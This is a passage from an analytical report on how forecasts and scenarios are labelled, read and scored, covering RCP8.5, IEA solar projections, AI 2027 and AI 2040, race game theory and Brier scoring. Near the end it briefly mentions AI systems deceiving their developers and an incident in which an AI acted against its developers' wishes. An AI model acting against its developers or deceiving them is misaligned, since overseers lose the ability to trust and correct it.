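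Modellers call a future without climate policy a baseline. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) places RCP8.5 at around the 90th percentile of the baselines available at the time, so an accurate label would have been "a high-end future without climate policy". Many papers called it "business as usual", which most people take to mean "where we are heading". Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

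The label was confusing from the start, though. Kummer (2015) quotes the 2011 paper as calling the pathway "a relatively conservative business as usual case". Detlef van Vuuren, a leading scenario developer, told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, that RCP8.5 was always meant as a low-probability, high-risk scenario. Readers of the original paper could hardly have guessed that from the phrase "business as usual".

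Writing in *Nature* in January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to see the term "business as usual" go but did not think dropping it would achieve much. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5. Their institute, Woodwell Climate Research Center, reports in *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* that they found total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and that it was also the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. They argued that using a lower pathway for those years would assume cuts that nobody had made.

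The 1% match in total emissions over the first 15 years is weak evidence of which pathway the world is following, because all four pathways used actual emissions up to 2005 and differ most in later decades. A total can also stay close to a pathway for years after the trend has changed. Global emissions grew more slowly in the 2010s, and McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways. Schwalm's team had a better argument about planning. Somebody designing a sea wall to last until 2050 has good reason to test it against a high scenario such as RCP8.5, but that isn't a reason to expect the scenario to happen.

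Schmidt seems to have underestimated the label's effect. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a South Korean study from 2021, describes RCP8.5 as what happens "if the current carbon dioxide emissions continue", and predicts the effect of policy by comparing damage under RCP8.5 with damage under RCP4.5. But emissions triple under RCP8.5 instead of staying at their current level. If the baseline is too high, the policy appears to prevent more damage than it does.

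The same error can exaggerate the world's progress so far. The new medium scenario, which reflects current policies, leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. That is 1.7°C less than under RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues prefer to compare it with the average of the published baselines, about 3.5°C, which makes the improvement 0.7°C. They add that nobody can know the true baseline, because it describes a world that did not happen.

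Researchers retired the scenario in April 2026. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* analyses a separate set of probabilistic projections, in which emissions in 2100 have well under a 1% chance of exceeding those in RCP8.5's successor. In May Donald Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission, and it does not design the scenarios. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, also got the IPCC's role slightly wrong in its headline *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions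 scenario*.

A scenario cannot be wrong as a forecast if it was never meant as one. But some scientists had called this scenario "business as usual", which made Trump's charge much easier to believe. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that complaints about the label were "a reasonable criticism".

The seven new scenarios have plainer names that describe their emissions, such as "High" and "Medium". Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities, because researchers disagree on the judgements needed to calculate them, but they expect the extremes to be less likely than the scenarios in between. Readers may well treat "Medium" as the new business-as-usual scenario.

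### The International Energy Agency's solar scenarios

Both sides of the RCP8.5 dispute used scenarios from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, to judge where emissions were heading. The agency publishes these scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook* and says they are not forecasts. From 2010 its main scenario was the New Policies Scenario, which showed what would follow if governments carried out the policies they had already announced and no others.

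Solar power grew far faster than these scenarios allowed. Annual capacity additions stayed roughly level or fell in the scenarios in edition after edition. Actual additions rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 500 in 2024. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, drew attention to the pattern in 2017 with a chart in which the real figures climb steeply above nearly flat lines, one for each edition.

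Journalists and campaigners have used such comparisons to argue that the agency is bad at forecasting. *The Economist* wrote in 2024 that the IEA had predicted in 2009 that solar capacity would reach 244 gigawatts by 2030, and that the world passed this level in 2016. The agency can reply that this was not a prediction, because the scenarios assumed governments would add no new policies, and governments kept adding them.

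That reply explains only part of the error. A scenario with fixed policies still needs a forecast of costs, and the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 85% between 2010 and 2020, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Some of that fall came from new subsidies, which a fixed-policy scenario leaves out, but manufacturers also got better at making panels as they made more of them. An error in the same direction for more than ten years suggests that the model was wrong too. The agency that published the scenario could measure the model's share of the error by rerunning its old models with the policies that governments adopted. Any gap that remained would come from the modelling.

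The IEA also encouraged the misreading, because for years it called the New Policies Scenario its "central scenario". An official deciding in 2012 how many gas plants to approve would naturally have taken that to mean the expected one. In 2019 the agency renamed it the Stated Policies Scenario, to make clear that it included only what governments had already announced. In November 2025 it revived an older, more restrictive scenario, Current Policies, in which oil demand keeps growing until 2050 rather than peaking around 2030 as it does under Stated Policies. Publishing the two side by side at least shows readers how much the projections depend on the policies assumed.

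### What the title *AI 2040* conveys

Someone who sees only "AI 2040" has little reason to expect a recommendation, because titles made of a subject and a year usually belong to forecasts, as with *AI 2027*. The subtitle, "Plan A", corrects this impression, but people shorten titles in conversation and headlines.

The 2040 date for superintelligence depends on the deal, and in July 2026 Kokotajlo's median for takeoff was still the end of 2028. But a person who remembered *AI 2027* could reasonably have thought that month that the same group now expected superintelligence 13 years later. In November the group published a forecast with 2027 in its title, so anyone following only the titles would have seen the date move from 2027 to 2040 and back within 20 months.

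The title *AI 2027* made the danger seem nearer than most of its authors believed. The newer title is too reassuring, which is a worse error in a warning. Ngo complains that people will hear only that the authors want AI to take over by 2040. That is a different misreading, but a single title can produce both. A title such as "Plan A: delaying superintelligence" would have been duller but clearer. Authors can easily test a title by showing it to 20 people who know nothing about the project and asking them what the writers expect to happen.

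### Forecasts that change the outcome

People can also act on a scenario. The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 with the example of a sound bank. A rumour spreads that it is about to fail, the depositors rush to withdraw their money, and it fails. A forecast is self-defeating when people who hear that a disaster is coming take steps that prevent it.

Chris Smith, one of the researchers behind the new climate scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". Hausfather and colleagues give the world less credit for this, because they doubt that a tripling of emissions was ever very plausible, though they think a doubling was. Neither view shows that the warnings themselves had much effect. Solar power became cheap through American research in the 1950s and 1970s, followed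 by German and Japanese subsidies and Chinese investment, and some of that began long before RCP8.5 existed.

A forecaster can allow for this influence in principle. Suppose that publishing a probability p of a US–China race frightens governments into caution, so that the real probability becomes 0.72 − 0.2p. The forecaster needs a figure that is still right after people have read it:

p = 0.72 − 0.2p, which gives p = 0.6

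If publication instead makes each government more suspicious, and the real probability becomes 0.48 + 0.2p, the accurate forecast is again 0.6. These figures are illustrative. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that under fairly general conditions there is a forecast that stays accurate after it is published. The forecast of 60% is accurate in both cases, although the warning cut the risk by 12 percentage points in the first and raised it by 12 in the second. A good forecasting record therefore cannot show whether publishing did harm.

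Ngo believes that scenarios like *AI 2040* do this kind of harm when they treat a race between the US and China as the default, because they make restraint look naive. Ngo expects that well before superintelligence, AI will cause so much political trouble inside both countries that their leaders will want to be cautious. The opposing view is that a warning has to describe what will happen if nobody acts. If writers expect a race but leave it out, readers will not see why anybody needs a treaty.

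Whether Ngo is right depends partly on what leaders want. In this invented example, a president scores each outcome for the US:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 | 0 |
| US races | 7 | 4 |

If the president thinks China will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 7q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 3q. Holding back is better when q is above 4/7, or about 57%. A vivid story that lowers the president's estimate from 60% to 50% would start a race that neither country wanted. But if racing ahead of a cautious China were worth 12 instead of 7, racing would be better whatever the president believed. Talk of a race would then do little damage, and only inspections and penalties could change the choice.

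History offers some support for Ngo. In the late 1950s, American officials and journalists warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it. By September 1961, US intelligence had learned that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The US still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force during the 1960s. The mistaken warning was only one of several causes, since the air force and its suppliers also wanted the missiles.

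*AI 2027* may also have influenced US vice president JD Vance, who has read it, according to 80,000 Hours. When Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked him in May 2025 whether the US could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. This is the same reasoning as in the table. But Vance probably would have seen China as a rival without reading the scenario, since the US had been restricting chip exports to China since 2022.

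Any single scenario probably has a small effect on this rivalry, and authors who expect a race would be dishonest to hide it. They can still avoid much of the harm that worries Ngo by giving the race a probability. *AI 2040* put the odds of the race, Plan D, at 25–50%. Calling the race "the most likely of several futures" is more accurate than calling it "the default", and it leaves a president some reason to find out what China would do.

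### A template for publishing a claim

Most of the misreadings above began when a piece of information went missing, such as the condition or the fact that the scenario was an extreme. An author can reduce this risk by publishing the important claims in a fixed form. Here is the report's running example in that form, with illustrative figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No AI system is much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task before 1 January 2035, as judged by a named panel |
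| Type | Conditional forecast |
| Condition | By 31 December 2029, the US and China have each halted large training runs for at least 90 days and let the other's inspectors into their largest data centres |
| Probability | 70% if the condition holds and 30% if it does not; 10% that it holds |
| Dates | Made on 5 December 2026; condition settled at the end of 2029; claim settled at the start of 2035 |
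| Author's preference | Wants the condition to hold |
| What would change the estimate | Down to 50% if inspectors miss hidden training in a trial; up to 80% if the deal also limits research into better algorithms |

The row for the author's preference lets readers judge whether hope has affected the numbers. A 10% estimate of the deal's chances is more convincing from an advocate than from an opponent.

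Authors most often leave out the last row. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is a good model. It grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that predicted AGI by 2027. The scorecard rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

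Few journalists will reprint a table, so the author also needs a sentence that gives the main estimates together: "We think a US–China slowdown is unlikely (10%), but if one starts by the end of 2029, there is a 70% chance that superintelligence does not arrive before 2035." The first half of that sentence is still true if quoted alone. When the estimate changes, the author should print the old and new figures side by side and make sure they measure the same thing. This would have prevented the confusion of mode and median in January's press reports.

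### Scoring a forecast whose condition fails

Suppose a forecaster made four forecasts at the end of 2026 and checks them in January 2030. (The outcomes are invented.)

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress limits the computing power used for AI research by mid-2027 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| The US and China sign a joint text on testing AI by the end of 2027 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
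| AI makes a leading company's research at least three times as fast by the end of 2027 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| If an inspected slowdown begins by the end of 2029, it lasts at least two years | 70% | No slowdown began | Void |

The Brier score, which averages the squared errors, is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.07. The fourth forecast is left out of both the sum and the count. Treating it as a failure, because no slowdown lasted two years, would add an error of 0.49 and give 0.70 / 4 = 0.175. Treating it as a perfect forecast would give 0.21 / 4, or about 0.05. Under that rule, a forecaster could improve any record by adding predictions about things that will never happen.

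The void forecast mattered most to anyone thinking of supporting a slowdown. It helps a little if an author forecasts how likely superintelligence is both with a deal and without one, because one of the two forecasts will eventually be scored. If a deal is unlikely, that will nearly always be the forecast without a deal.

Scoring all the combinations at once does not solve the problem either. In the earlier table of four futures, the two with a deal had probabilities of 3% and 7%. If there is no deal and superintelligence arrives before 2035, the squared errors for all four add up to

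0.03² + 0.07² + (0.63 − 1)² + 0.27² ≈ 0.216

A forecaster who thought the deal would work only half the time, and so gave 5% to each of the two futures with a deal, would score 0.215. The two forecasters disagree sharply about whether the deal would work, but their scores are nearly the same. For unlikely policies, readers have to judge the conditional forecast mostly by its reasoning and by evidence from smaller trials, such as whether inspectors can catch hidden training.

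A recommendation has no Brier score. Even if governments adopted Plan A and catastrophe followed, that would not prove the advice was bad, because Kokotajlo allowed for that risk and thought every alternative was worse. A fair judge would ask whether the reasons for the plan held up, for example whether inspections worked and whether a race would have been more dangerous. The judge could also consider any effects the advice had before anyone adopted it. If it prompted companies to build devices for monitoring chips, that would count in its favour even without a deal.

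### Grades for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* covered 2025 in some detail, so people could begin checking it within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared each numerical prediction with what had happened and found that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, events that the story placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months and fall in December 2027. The takeoff would run from then until mid-2029. AI Futures Project expected the growth of computing power to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

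The 65% depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group first averaged within each category to keep computing power from dominating, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The group explained its choice of method, which gave the lower figures.

The individual results varied widely. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, a gain about one-fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The leading company was three to nine months ahead in the story, but AI Futures Project thought the real lead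 was two months at most.

Two of the grades were hard to settle even though the facts were known. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error. The grade for how much AI was speeding up AI research depended on a starting estimate for early 2025, which the group later lowered because a METR trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. In a comment under the post, AI Futures Project called the resulting grade "arguably" too harsh.

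Predictions made in words were easier to satisfy. The group judged most of them on pace, but admitted that one passage, on how companies train their models, was already true when it published the story. A reader gave a lower grade to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", because nobody had defined the word.

Outsiders have mostly graded the story more informally. One reader, who had assessed it the previous November, would have put the pace at 75–80%. Another asked ChatGPT, which gave 70% for mid-March 2026. Neither estimate came with a checkable method. In July Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that events were going roughly as he had expected, with two differences. The Hugging Face hack was a worse case of an AI acting against its developers' wishes than anything the story describes in 2026, and the Trump administration had been more willing to restrain AI companies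 than the government in the story. By November the group estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the story, after grading it as behind nine months earlier.

Grades like these are hard to interpret without other forecasts to compare them with. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked many people about the same year. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%, so *AI 2027*'s error on that benchmark was a common one. Respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas *AI 2027* came close on OpenAI's revenue.

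Even a long record of predictions can be hard to judge if they were made without probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if most people had given the events a one in ten chance, but poor if the report had presented them as nearly certain.

Another problem is that *AI 2027* tells a single story. Most of its 15 numbers rise or fall with the general speed of AI progress, so they are not 15 separate tests. They also provide little evidence about the parts of the story that people argue over, such as whether AI systems will deceive their developers and whether governments will race. Suppose someone who expects a takeoff gave OpenAI a 60% chance of reaching $20 billion in revenue in 2025, and someone who expects slow, ordinary progress gave it 50%. When OpenAI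 reaches that figure, the odds in favour of a takeoff should rise by a factor of only 1.2.

RCP8.5 matched total emissions to within 1% for 15 years, and researchers have since ruled it out. A good match in the early years is strong evidence only if rival accounts predicted something different. For *AI 2027*, that test comes mostly in 2027, when AI in the scenario goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. In February, the AI Futures Project guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin on time.
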